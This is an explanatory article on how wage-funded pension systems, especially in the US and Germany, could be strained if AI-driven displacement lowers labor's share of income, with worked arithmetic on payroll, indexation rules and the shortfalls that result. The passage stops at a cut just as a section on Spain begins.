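# Pension systems built on wage income under rapid AI-driven labor displacement

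## How pensions came to be paid out of wages

A pension is a regular income for retired people, and in most rich countries it is funded from the wages of people who are still working. Governments charge contributions on wages to finance public pensions, and workers and their employers put another share of wages into private ones. This arrangement is well over a century old and rests on the assumption that wages will remain a large and fairly steady share of national income. If artificial intelligence took over much paid work quickly, income would move from workers to the owners of capital, and pension systems could lose part of their revenue even while the economy grew. The effect would depend on how a country's pensions work.

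### The basic types

A pay-as-you-go system pays pensions from the contributions or taxes that the state collects in the same year. Germany's public pension works this way. According to *Social insurance under pressure to reform* (2026), a report by the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government, the German social insurance funds spend most contributions immediately on current benefits instead of saving them. A nurse's contribution for March goes to people who are already retired, and in return the nurse gains a claim on the contributions of later workers.

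In a funded pension, contributions buy shares, bonds and other assets, which are used to pay the pension decades later. Australian employers, for example, must pay the equivalent of 12 percent of a worker's earnings into an investment account in the worker's name.

Pensions also differ in who bears the risk. Under a defined benefit scheme, a formula fixes the pension, and taxpayers, employers or the next generation of contributors have to find the money. US Social Security works this way, with benefits based on a worker's 35 best years of earnings. Under a defined contribution scheme, such as the Australian accounts, only the payment in is fixed, so a saver whose fund drops by a third just before retirement gets a smaller pension. Funded pensions can be of either type. Dutch occupational funds have long held very large portfolios to back defined benefit promises, but according to the OECD's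 *Architecture of national pension systems*, Dutch workers will build up all new pension rights in defined contribution form from 2028.

Sweden combines features of both. Most of a Swedish worker's public pension contribution goes to current pensioners, as in Germany, but the pension agency also records it in a notional account, which grows each year at a rate set by formula. No assets back the balance. When the worker retires, the agency converts the balance into a monthly pension based partly on life expectancy. Countries with notional accounts use different growth rates. Sweden and Norway use the growth of average wages, as the OECD's *Recent pension reforms* records, while Latvia and Poland use the growth of the total wage bill and Italy uses GDP growth. These rates stay close together as long as employment and the division of national income hold steady, but they would diverge if either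 changed sharply.

Germany calculates pensions using points. A worker earns one point for a year of contributions at average earnings, and half a point for a year at half the average. The value of a point rose to €42.52 a month in July 2026 (Logan, 2026, *German pensions to rise by 4,24 percent in July*), so 45 years at the average wage now yield a pension of about €1,913 a month before deductions.

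### Bismarck, Roosevelt and the alternative

Germany's system began with an 1889 law, passed under Chancellor Otto von Bismarck, that insured workers against disability and old age and paid an old-age pension from age seventy. Bismarck hoped to draw workers away from the Social Democrats, and he wanted the state to pay far more of the cost than it eventually did, so that workers would owe their security to it. Parliament objected to the taxes this would require. In the compromise, workers and employers each paid half of a contribution graded by wages, and the imperial treasury added a fixed sum to every pension. Charging wages was also practical because employers handled them every week. Workers who had paid in acquired a legal right to a pension, whereas the poor law had offered only relief.

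The United States decided to fund pensions from wages in 1935, during the Great Depression. Few Americans then paid income tax, but employers everywhere kept payrolls. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted a program that financed itself, partly because he believed it would be hard to take pensions away from people who had paid for them. Collection began in 1937, with workers and employers each paying 1 percent of the first $3,000 of a worker's yearly pay.

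Germany and the United States both at first meant to build up substantial reserves. Inflation destroyed Germany's in the early 1920s, and after the reform of 1957 the country moved to paying pensions from current contributions, a system known as pay-as-you-go. Congress moved the American program in the same direction in 1939, when it brought forward the first monthly benefits. Pay-as-you-go is attractive at the start because pensions can begin before anyone has saved for them. Ida May Fuller of Vermont, who received the first monthly Social Security check in 1940, had paid $24.75 in payroll tax and collected nearly $23,000 in benefits.

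Denmark in 1891 and New Zealand in 1898 instead paid pensions to the elderly poor out of general taxation, without requiring contributions. Both countries now have a basic pension based on residence rather than past earnings. The OECD counts eight member countries that offer future retirees a pension of this sort. Another ten, including Britain, have a basic pension that requires contributions but pays a cleaner the same as a banker who contributed for as many years.

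None of these countries has fully separated pensions from wages. Danish workers also save for retirement through funded schemes that take contributions from their pay. New Zealand has come closest, since it and Ireland are the only OECD members without a compulsory earnings-related pension. But New Zealand funds its basic pension from general taxation, much of which is income tax on wages.

### The US payroll tax and its trust fund

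The Social Security payroll tax is 12.4 percent of earnings, according to the Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). Employees and employers pay 6.2 percent each, and the self-employed pay the full amount. The tax applies only to earnings up to a cap, which is $184,500 in 2026 and rises by $7,800 in 2027 (Bell, *Taxable Social Security wage base in 2027 will be $192,300*, 2026). In 2026, a job paying $60,000 therefore brings in $7,440, while a job paying $184,500 and one paying $1 million each bring in $22,878. The tax does not apply to dividends, rents or company profits.

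In 2025 this tax supplied 91.3 percent of Social Security's revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026). Interest and income tax on benefits made up almost all of the rest. From 1983 to 2009 tax revenue exceeded benefits, and the surpluses went into two trust funds, one for retirement and survivors' benefits and one for disability benefits. By law the money must be invested in securities backed by the US government. The funds therefore earn interest but own no part of any company, so a boom in profits or share prices would add nothing to them directly.

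Reserves peaked at $2.91 trillion in 2020 and have fallen since. Social Security took in $1,449 billion in 2025 and spent $1,609 billion, according to the Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) (the initials stand for Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance). The fund covered the difference of $160 billion and ended the year with $2,561 billion. The Trustees' best estimates of what comes next are these:

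| Fund | Reserves run out | Share of benefits payable then | Share payable in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement and survivors | Fourth quarter of 2032 | 78% | 62% |
| Disability | Not before 2100 | 100% | 100% |
| The two combined | Third quarter of 2034 | 83% | 65% |
| Medicare hospital insurance | Second quarter of 2033 | 89% | 93% |

Payroll tax would keep coming in after the reserves ran out, but Social Security may not borrow, so without a change in the law benefits would drop to what current revenue covers. A retiree due $2,000 a month would get $1,560 at the end of 2032. If the retirement and disability funds were combined, the reserves would last longer and the cut would be smaller, because the disability fund is in surplus. But the Social Security Trustees point out that Congress would first have to let the two funds share their money. Medicare's hospital insurance, which pays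 for older Americans' inpatient care, draws mainly on a separate payroll tax of 2.9 percent with no cap on taxable wages.

### A shortfall that comes from demography

These deficits would exist even without AI. In a pay-as-you-go system, the contribution rate needed to cover benefits equals the number of pensioners per worker multiplied by the average pension as a share of the average taxable wage. The United States has about 185 million covered workers and 71 million beneficiaries, or 2.6 workers for each beneficiary. If the average benefit is 40 percent of the average taxable wage, the required rate is 0.40 divided by 2.6, or 15.4 percent. The Social Security Trustees expect the ratio of workers to beneficiaries to fall to about 1.9 by 2075 as smaller generations replace larger ones at working age, which would raise the required rate to 21 percent at the same benefit level. The Trustees'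 projections are close to these estimates. They put the program's cost at 15.37 percent of taxable payroll (the earnings on which the tax is charged) in 2026 and 20.45 percent in 2085, while revenue stays near 13 percent throughout.

The Social Security and Medicare Trustees project that Social Security's funding gap will average 4.42 percent of taxable payroll over 75 years, up from 3.82 percent in their projection a year earlier. To close it and keep a year's reserve, Congress would have to raise the payroll tax immediately and permanently from 12.4 to about 16.8 percent. The Trustees attribute most of the increase in the gap to demographic data and assumptions, chiefly a lower expected birth rate (1.75 children per woman instead of 1.90) and less immigration. Most of the rest comes from a 2025 tax law that reduced the income tax retirees pay on their benefits. Revisions to economic data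 and assumptions, including somewhat faster growth in productivity and real earnings, narrowed the gap by a tenth of a percentage point. The projected deficit therefore does not result from a forecast of displaced workers.

The program's cost levels off in the long run as a share of GDP but keeps climbing for longer as a share of taxable payroll. The Center for Retirement Research (2026) at Boston College attributes this to health benefits, which take up a growing share of employers' spending on staff and are exempt from the payroll tax. As a result, the taxed part of pay slowly falls behind the economy for a reason unrelated to the number of old people. A fall in labor's share of income would have a similar effect.

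In Germany the same pressure raises the contribution rate, which adjusts when reserves run low. The rate is 18.6 percent of gross pay up to a ceiling, split equally between worker and employer. Germany's pension insurers will hold it there in 2027 by drawing down their reserve, but they expect it to reach 19.7 percent in 2028, which would be the first increase in more than two decades, according to the Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Wenn die Reserve schrumpft* (2026). Without reform, the rate would pass 21 percent by 2050 while the standard pension would fall to 46.1 percent of average earnings, according to the labor ministry (BMAS) in *Stabilität und Gerechtigkeit in der Rente auch in Zukunft* (2026). The government's response includes a later retirement age as people live longer and a compulsory funded pension on the Swedish model.

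German wages also fund health, long-term care and unemployment insurance. The German Council of Economic Experts expects the combined contribution rate, including pensions, to rise from 42.3 percent in 2026 to almost 50 percent by 2040, again because of ageing.

Forecasts of this kind can be wrong. German officials once projected that the pension contribution rate would rise after 2007, but it fell from 19.9 percent to 18.6 percent in 2018. BMAS attributes the fall to more women in paid work and the arrival of workers from abroad, which brought in more wages than expected. This offers some reassurance about ageing, but it also shows how much the system's finances depend on employment. The ageing itself is hardly in doubt. OECD countries had on average 22 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2000 and have 33 now, and the OECD projects 52 by 2050. Any loss of wages to AI would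 add to the strain on systems already short of contributors, while any AI-driven rise in wages would ease it.

### Three links between wages and pensions

Pensions can depend on wages through the contributions collected from today's workers, the benefits those workers earn for later, and private saving out of pay. A country can have one of these links without the others. When an American loses a job to automation and never finds another, the payroll tax on that job stops, the earnings record behind the worker's future Social Security benefit stops growing, and deposits stop going into the worker's 401(k), the tax-favored savings account that many US employers offer. A New Zealander in the same position would still receive the full basic pension at 65, having lived in the country long enough. The New Zealand government would lose the income tax on the lost wage, and the worker would lose whatever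 they might have saved from it.

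## The labor share, the wage bill and taxable payroll

A government's revenue from pension contributions on wages depends on three quantities. The labor share is the part of national income that people receive for their work, as wages, salaries and benefits such as employer-paid health insurance. The wage bill is the total amount employers pay in wages in a year, or the number of workers times the average wage. Taxable payroll is the part of the wage bill on which the government charges contributions, after exemptions and any earnings cap.

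The labor share, the wage bill and taxable payroll can move in different directions. If profits double while total wages rise by a tenth, the labor share falls but the wage bill grows. If that entire increase in wages goes to executives who already earn more than the cap on taxable earnings, taxable payroll does not change.

### From national income to contributions

One formula connects them:

contributions = contribution rate × taxable part of earnings × earnings as part of compensation × labor share × GDP

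Earnings here means wages plus self-employment income. Compensation also includes employers' other spending on staff, mainly health insurance, pension contributions and their half of the payroll tax.

Of every $100 of American GDP in 2025, about $58 went to employees and the self-employed, the Social Security Trustees estimate. Wages made up roughly 82 percent of employees' compensation, and applying that share to the whole $58 gives about $48 of earnings. About 83 percent of earnings in the program fall below the cap on taxable earnings, which leaves $40, and the 12.4 percent tax on that amount yields just under $5. Actual receipts are somewhat lower, partly because some government employees are outside Social Security and partly because the tax does not apply to the health premiums that many workers pay out of their gross wages.

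Because the factors multiply, a 10 percent fall in any one lowers contributions by 10 percent, and a rise in one can cancel a fall in another. AI could affect every factor except the contribution rate, which legislators set. It could raise GDP while lowering the labor share, and change how the remaining pay divides between people above and below the cap.

### How fast the economy would have to grow

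A falling labor share shrinks the wage bill only if the share falls faster than the economy grows. Suppose the share drops from 50 to 35 percent of GDP and wages remain a constant fraction of compensation. Workers then receive 30 percent less of each dollar of GDP, so GDP has to reach 50/35, or about 1.43, times its starting level to keep the wage bill unchanged. If the fall takes T years, the necessary annual growth rate g satisfies (1 + g)^T ≈ 1.43.

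The table shows results for faster and slower falls in the labor share. The last column shows how the real wage bill would change if GDP grew by 1.7 percent a year, roughly the long-run rate implied by the Trustees' assumptions about productivity, working hours and the labor force.

| Years the fall takes | Annual GDP growth that keeps the wage bill level | Change in the wage bill if GDP grows 1.7% a year |
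|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4% | −24% |
| 10 | 3.6% | −17% |
| 20 | 1.8% | −2% |
| 30 | 1.2% | +16% |

If the labor share fell over twenty years, ordinary economic growth would almost make up for the fall. The wage bill would end 2 percent smaller, though with a constant labor share it would have grown by 40 percent, and the pensions it has to support would probably have grown too. If the same fall took five years, the economy would have to grow nearly three times as fast as US nonfarm business output has since late 2019 to keep the wage bill from shrinking. That output has grown by an average of 2.7 percent a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

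The two rates are linked, however. Employers who replace workers very quickly presumably do so because the machines are much cheaper or better, which should raise output. The worst case for a pension system is what economists call "so-so" automation, in which machines are just good enough to replace people but add little to production. The labor share then falls without enough growth to compensate.

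*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, uses a similar calculation to argue that the US tax base is safe. ITIF starts from a labor share of 57 percent and total tax revenue of $4.7 trillion. With normal growth, revenue would reach $4.9 trillion a year later. For revenue to fall below its starting level instead, the labor share would have to drop to about 52 percent within that year. To hold revenue there, the share would have to keep falling, to 47 percent in the second year and 21 percent by the tenth. ITIF calls this borderline implausible, since the share has declined by an average of only 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years.

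ITIF's arithmetic is sound for the federal budget but too optimistic for a pension fund. It counts all taxes and assumes that non-labor revenue grows with GDP, which offsets much of the Treasury's loss on wages. Social Security has little revenue besides the payroll tax to offset such a loss. ITIF's growth rate, about 4.5 percent a year, also includes inflation. At that rate, revenue from a tax on wages alone falls below its starting level if the labor share is under 37 percent in year ten. Most pensions rise with prices or wages, so it makes more sense to leave inflation out. At real growth of 1.7 percent, the threshold in year ten is about 48 percent.

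A drop from 57 to 48 percent in a decade would be far smaller than a fall to 21 percent, but it would still be extraordinary. It amounts to a decline of 1.7 percent a year. The steepest decline over any full business cycle since 1969 was 0.95 percent a year, between 2001 and 2007, according to the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026).

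### What the US actuaries assume

In their 75-year projections, Social Security's actuaries assume that the ratio of compensation to GDP will stay constant between 2035 and 2100. They make this assumption in their optimistic and pessimistic scenarios as well as in their best estimate. They reason that the shares of output going to labor and capital "tend toward stable proportions in the long run."

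The Social Security Trustees expect the labor share to rise from 58.0 percent in 2025 to 61.2 percent by 2035. Even in their pessimistic scenario, it recovers to 60.5 percent. None of their three official scenarios therefore includes a labor share that stays at its present level or falls.

There are reasons to expect some recovery. The ratio averaged 62.1 percent from 1969 to 2019, rose through most of the 1990s, and was as high as 61.7 percent in 2020. But it averaged only 60.4 percent in the cycle that ended in 2019 and has dropped quickly since. If it stayed at 58 percent, taxable payroll from 2035 on would be about 5 percent smaller than the actuaries project, with GDP unchanged. If it kept declining at its 1999 to 2024 average of 0.34 percent a year, it would reach 45 percent by 2100, and taxable payroll would be more than a quarter below the projection. This second scenario extends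 the existing trend and assumes no acceleration from AI.

The next factor is the share of compensation paid as earnings. The actuaries assume that this share will shrink by 0.09 percent a year after 2035 as untaxed health benefits continue to grow, which would remove nearly 6 percent of the base over 65 years. Employer health insurance rose from 1.7 percent of compensation in 1969 to 7.1 percent in 2009 but has since leveled off, and the ratio of earnings to compensation did not change on balance between 1990 and 2019. The actuaries' assumption is therefore more cautious than recent experience would require.

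The taxable ratio is the share of covered earnings that falls below the cap on taxable earnings. It was 89.6 percent in 1983, fell to 82.6 percent by 2000 and stood at 83.3 percent in 2024. The actuaries assume 82.5 percent by 2035 and little change afterward. The cap rises automatically with average wages, but the ratio still fell because pay at the top grew much faster than the average. The Social Security Administration points to stock options, the expansion of finance and a 1986 tax cut that led some high earners to take more of their income as taxable pay. If the ratio had stayed at its 1983 level, the same tax rate would bring in 7 to 8 percent more today, which is why so many reform proposals involve raising the cap.

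*Social Security and the Vanishing Paycheck*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, points out that the national accounts count some of what executives gained from the 1980s on as wages. The official labor share therefore understates how much ordinary workers lost, and much of that executive pay lies above the payroll tax cap. AI could widen the gap between the highest-paid and other workers if it raised the pay of a few people while replacing many others or lowering their pay. It could also narrow the gap if the best-paid professionals were the most exposed.

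The actuaries discuss AI only as a source of productivity. They note an emerging consensus that it is a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity, but no consensus on how much it will add to growth or for how long. They assume long-run productivity growth of 1.63 percent a year, the same as in 2025. They think a temporary boost from AI would help lift growth from the low rates of 2007 to 2019 back to that average. They do not consider whether AI might also lower the labor share, although in their framework higher productivity increases payroll tax revenue only to the extent that it raises wages. Between 1973 and 2019, productivity grew by 1.52 percent a year and average real earnings by 0.84 percent. About a quarter of the difference came from the falling ratio of compensation to GDP. The rest came from shorter hours, more spending on benefits and a gap between two measures of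 inflation.

### What the labor share has done

The US labor share is very low by historical standards, but its exact level depends on what one counts.

| What counts as labor income | Divided by | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits, with an estimate for the work of the self-employed | Output of nonfarm businesses | 52.7% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Pay and benefits of employees only | Gross domestic income | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
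| Pay and benefits of employees plus all net income of the self-employed | GDP | 58.0% (2025) |

The first series, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). It fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*) and was lower still in the third. The second series is the source of recent headlines that workers now get less than half of national income. It was 51.9 percent in 2024, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below 50 percent since records began in 1929 (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026). The third series is the most useful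 for pension finance because the self-employed also pay the payroll tax.

The contribution base can grow even when the labor share is at a record low. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly compensation in American nonfarm businesses rose by 4.2 percent, or 0.7 percent after inflation, and hours worked rose by 0.2 percent. Total compensation in these businesses therefore grew by almost 1 percent in real terms. Output grew by 2.6 percent, so labor's share fell. At present, American payrolls are growing more slowly than the economy, which is a milder problem than an absolute decline.

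The series also cannot show what caused the decline. Most of the fall since 1960 happened before people used chatbots at work. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, cites Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who says that the surprising productivity gains of recent years also predate AI. Economists disagree over how much of the long decline to attribute to automation, weaker bargaining power and changes in how business income is recorded (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026). For example, a dentist who incorporates her practice and takes profits in place of part of her salary lowers the measured labor share while doing the same work, and she may also lower her payroll tax.

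### Signs of displacement so far

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), from RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and they name AI as a possible cause. New claims for unemployment benefits were at multi-decade lows in early December 2026.

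This is good evidence that white-collar hiring has been weak for more than three years, and it shows why layoff figures could miss slow displacement. A graduate who never gets a first office job is not counted as laid off, but the pension system still loses the contributions. The evidence that AI is the cause is much weaker. The size of the gap depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and the decline began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few employers could have replaced staff with it. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and many firms had hired heavily just after the pandemic.

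Even if every missing job meant a missing contributor, the loss would be less than 1 percent of the 185 million workers Social Security covers. The loss of payroll could be somewhat larger, because white-collar jobs pay more than average, or smaller, because many of the people affected presumably have other work.

AI may affect pay before it affects employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It measured exposure by how people used Anthropic's Claude, whereas most earlier studies had relied on judgments about which tasks AI could do in principle. It then tested whether pay and employment in the heavily exposed occupations diverged from the others after 2023. Real wage growth in the exposed group was 6.7 percent lower, but the paper detected no effect on employment. The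 loss was greatest in the bottom quarter of the wage distribution, at 10.7 percent, while top earners showed no significant change.

Edlich and Slok estimate that AI has reduced labor income by $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, with the largest effect among service workers and none among the highly paid. If that pattern is real, it is a problem for Social Security, because the payroll tax applies to every dollar that low earners make. The loss is small so far. At a tax rate of 12.4 percent, it would cost the program about $3.5 billion a year, or a quarter of 1 percent of its payroll tax revenue. The finding is also open to doubt. The method attributes to AI anything else that happened to the exposed occupations after 2023, and the usage data come from a single company and may not reflect how employers in general use AI. The pattern also seems odd, because the highly paid are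 often thought to use AI the most.

None of these studies measures what would happen if AI took over work on a much larger scale; there are only scenarios for that. Anthropic has outlined three levels of disruption to the US job market, and *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes what they could mean over as little as four years. Such scenarios are useful for stress-testing a pension system, but they are not evidence that the disruption is coming.

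### Whether the labor share could collapse

The argument that the labor share will collapse depends on three premises all being true: AI becomes able to do most tasks more cheaply than people can, new tasks that need people do not appear fast enough to replace the old ones, and the gains go to those who own the machines. Economists dispute each of them.

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo considers the extreme case in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the work that growth depends on, which he calls bottleneck work, though people may keep some other jobs. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Because computing power keeps growing and the amount of human work does not, the labor share tends toward zero, but wages need not. The contribution base could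 therefore hold steady for decades while shrinking to a tiny share of a growing economy.

Charles Jones of Stanford, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), describes production as a chain limited by its weakest links, which are the tasks that stay hard to automate. Hospital treatment, for example, may require both diagnosis and hands-on nursing. If AI makes diagnosis almost free, the hospital can treat more patients only by finding more nurses, so nursing takes up a larger share of its spending. On this view, AI could perform most of the tasks in an economy and people could still earn most of the income, because their work would be scarce.

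This is a strong objection to inferring a collapse from the number of tasks that AI can do. It is weaker as a long-term guarantee, because it holds only while there are indispensable tasks that machines cannot do. If robots became able to do nursing work, the hospital's wage bill could fall quickly after years of holding up well, and a pension system that relied on that stability would have little warning.

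The second premise concerns whether new tasks are created as fast as old ones are lost. INET, drawing on work by Restrepo and Daron Acemoglu, argues that technology can shrink the labor share without eliminating jobs outright if it automates tasks faster than it creates new ones in which people have an advantage. ITIF replies that new tasks have always kept up in the past. It says industrial machinery, computers and the internet all displaced workers who then moved into other occupations, and by its measure the US labor share stayed largely between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023.

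*Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, with much of the growth in health care, construction and management. But about 11 million workers in shrinking occupations might have to change jobs, and only about one worker in seven could move into growing work with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require some credential. A cashier who spends two years qualifying as a medical technician may well end up paying higher pension contributions than before, but she pays little or nothing while she trains.

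The historical record is the best evidence on this premise, and it supports ITIF, but earlier machines could not learn the new occupations they helped create, such as loom mechanic. If AI systems can learn new tasks as quickly as people can, the number of new tasks matters much less, and the past two centuries are a poorer guide. Whether they can depends on how general the systems become, which cannot be predicted from labor-market data.

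Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that AI could stop workers from sharing in growth as they have in the past. Until now, machines have needed people to operate them, so as capital became plentiful, labor became the scarce factor and wages rose. If AI and robots can fully replace workers, additional capital would no longer require more people, and almost all income would eventually go to the owners of capital.

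Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are more hopeful about the transition because they find that wages can rise while the labor share falls. The average hourly wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per hour, and automation lowers the share but raises output per hour. They prove that, under certain conditions, a single labor share maximizes wages for any given amount of capital per worker. Above that level, further automation raises pay. Using a standard production function fitted to US data from 1954 to 2019, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the labor share raises the average wage by 2.4 percent, and that the falling share accounted for 16 percent of real wage growth over the period. They also find that the share is above the wage-maximizing level in eleven other rich countries.

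If that held in future, and people kept working as many hours, a falling labor share would enlarge the contribution base. But the result assumes competitive markets, and Autor and Kausik expect wages to drop if the share falls because firms gain market power. It also concerns average pay, which can rise even if some workers lose a lot or the gains are above the earnings cap. And their theorem implies that once the share is below the wage-maximizing level, a further fall reduces wages. Their American data cover a period in which the labor share fell by about 0.1 percent a year, whereas a fall from 50 to 35 percent over twenty years would be about 1.8 percent a year.

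## What happens to a pay-as-you-go pension when the wage bill lags behind output

A pay-as-you-go pension scheme could run short of money even if AI made a country much richer, because its revenue depends on the wage bill, not output. The size of the shortfall would depend on whether workers lost income through lower pay or fewer jobs, and on the rule for raising pensions.

### The yearly balance

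A scheme without reserves has to match its income and spending every year:

contribution rate × average wage × number of workers = average pension × number of pensioners

*The Design of Optimally Balanced Pay-as-you-go Social Security Systems* (Dognini, 2026) calls a scheme balanced when the contributions of younger generations equal the benefits of older ones. If we assume for simplicity that the government charges contributions on all wages, contribution revenue is the contribution rate times the wage bill. If the wage bill shrinks, the government can restore the balance by raising the contribution rate, cutting pensions, delaying retirement or bringing in money from outside the scheme.

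Dividing both sides by the wage bill gives the required contribution rate. As in the earlier American example, this rate equals the number of pensioners per worker times the average pension as a share of the average wage. The labor share does not appear in this formula. If pensions keep pace with average wages, only the number of pensioners per worker can change the required rate. The Social Security Trustees point out that their curves for that ratio and for the program's cost as a percentage of taxable payroll look strikingly alike.

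### The return on contributions

Contributors to a pay-as-you-go scheme buy no assets, but they still earn a return. Paul Samuelson worked this out in 1958, and Henry Aaron developed it in 1966. Suppose people work for one period and are retired for the next, and every generation pays 20 percent of its wages. If the next generation's wage bill is 30 percent larger, its contributions are also 30 percent larger, and retirees as a group get back $1.30 for every dollar they paid in. The scheme's return is therefore the growth rate of the wage bill, which is roughly the growth rate of the number of workers plus that of their average wage.

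Since the wage bill is the labor share times GDP, the same result can take another form:

return ≈ GDP growth + growth of the labor share

Both terms are in percent a year, and the last one is negative when the share falls. In the earlier example, the share falls from 50 to 35 percent of GDP over 20 years, or about 1.8 percent a year. If the economy grew at 3 percent a year, contributors would then get a return of only 1.2 percent.

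Aaron concluded that introducing a pay-as-you-go scheme can make everyone better off if the wage bill grows faster than the rate of interest. A falling labor share would make that condition harder to meet. Drees (2025), in *Resolving Aaron's Social Insurance Paradox*, disputes the conclusion by proving that a pay-as-you-go scheme is equivalent to a funded one that also pays out bonuses, so the apparent gain comes from holding fewer assets and not from a better way of providing pensions. The dispute is about whether a country should start such a scheme, and it does not affect how the return is calculated, which is what matters to people already in one.

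### A worked example

A hypothetical economy has a GDP of 100, a labor share of 50 percent, 100 workers and 40 pensioners. Each pension is half the average wage. Contributions at 20 percent of wages bring in 10, and pensions cost 10.

Over the next 20 years GDP grows by 3 percent a year after inflation and the labor share falls to 35 percent:

- GDP: 100 × 1.03²⁰ = 180.6
- Wage bill: 35% × 180.6 = 63.2
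- Contributions: 20% × 63.2 = 12.6

Contributions have grown by 26 percent, to 12.6, while the economy has grown by 81 percent. If the labor share had stayed constant, contributions would have reached 18.1. Whether 12.6 is enough depends on what pensions now cost.

The same wage bill of 63.2 could mean that all 100 people still have jobs and the average wage has risen by only 26 percent. It could also mean that 30 jobs have disappeared and the average wage of the remaining 70 workers has risen by 81 percent, as much as GDP. The table shows both outcomes under four rules for raising pensions, with the number of pensioners unchanged. For simplicity, each rule applies to both new and existing pensions.

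| Pensions rise with | Scheme's balance, slow wages | Pension as % of average wage | Scheme's balance, lost jobs | Pension as % of average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | +2.6 | 40% | +2.6 | 28% |
| Average wages | 0 | 50% | −5.4 | 50% |
| The wage bill | 0 | 50% | 0 | 35% |
| GDP | −5.4 | 71% | −5.4 | 50% |

If pensions rise only with prices, they still cost 10 and the scheme has a surplus of 2.6, or about 1.5 percent of GDP. This surplus comes at the expense of pensioners, who can buy what they could 20 years earlier but whose incomes have dropped well behind those of people in work. The surplus also depends on the number of pensioners staying constant. A 26 percent increase would use it up, and the United States expects a larger increase relative to its workforce.

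If pensions rise with average wages, the scheme's balance depends entirely on how many jobs are lost. With everyone working, pensions cost 12.6 and the scheme balances. If 30 percent of jobs are lost, pensions cost 18.1 and the scheme is short by 5.4, or 3 percent of GDP. To cover this gap from wages, the government would have to raise the contribution rate from 20 to 28.6 percent. If 15 percent of jobs are lost, the gap is 2.2, or 1.2 percent of GDP.

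A rule that raises pensions with the wage bill keeps the scheme balanced in both cases, because pensions then grow at the same rate as the scheme's income. But it passes the whole loss to pensioners. If 30 percent of jobs disappeared, a pension worth half the average wage would fall to about a third of it.

### Lower pay and fewer jobs

In a wage-indexed scheme, slow wage growth reduces both contributions and pension payments, while job losses reduce only contributions, at least until the people who lost their jobs retire with smaller pensions. A government therefore can't judge how much danger its pension scheme is in from the fall in the labor share alone.

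Models of automation often do not separate the effects of lost jobs from those of lower pay. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that the gap between productivity growth and wage growth equals the fall in the labor share. In the example, pay per worker falls 30 percent behind output per worker whether or not any jobs disappear, so this gap alone would not show whether jobs had been lost. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes how labor income behaves as an economy approaches full automation. To divide a fall in that income between lost jobs and lower pay, the model needs an additional assumption about which jobs people would still fill.

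Average wages can also mislead because they change when the mix of workers changes, even if nobody's pay does. Suppose five workers earn $40,000 each and five earn $80,000, for an average of $60,000. If two of the lower-paid workers lose their jobs, the average rises to $65,000. A scheme that indexes pensions to average wages would then raise them by 8 percent while its contributions fell by 13 percent. If two of the higher-paid workers lost their jobs instead, the average would fall by 8 percent and contributions by 27 percent. In both cases the required contribution rate rises by a quarter, because eight workers now support the same number of pensioners as ten did before.

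Average real earnings in the United States rose above their trend in 2020 and 2021 because most of the jobs lost in the pandemic were in low-wage sectors, according to the Social Security Administration (2026), and the effect had largely reversed by 2022. Displacement by AI could have a similar effect that lasts much longer. Autor and Kausik's finding that average wages can rise while the labor share falls is therefore reassuring for pensions only if employment holds up.

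The Social Security Administration's *2025 OASDI Trustees Report* (2025) offers some evidence of what a lower labor share would cost if it came through pay alone. The US trustees reduced their long-run assumption for the share from 62.8 to 61.2 percent of GDP, which the report attributes to the experience of recent decades. By itself, this change worsened Social Security's 75-year balance by 0.12 percent of taxable payroll.

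The figure is small for a 2.5 percent reduction in labor's share because the trustees expected the change to reduce average earnings, and lower earnings eventually mean lower benefits. If benefits had stayed the same while payroll shrank by that much, the cost would have been around 0.4 percent of payroll. By a crude extrapolation, a 30 percent fall in the share, also through lower average earnings, would cost around 1.4 percent of payroll, a little under a third of the program's present 75-year gap. The cost would be much higher with large job losses.

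### Spain: revenue falls first

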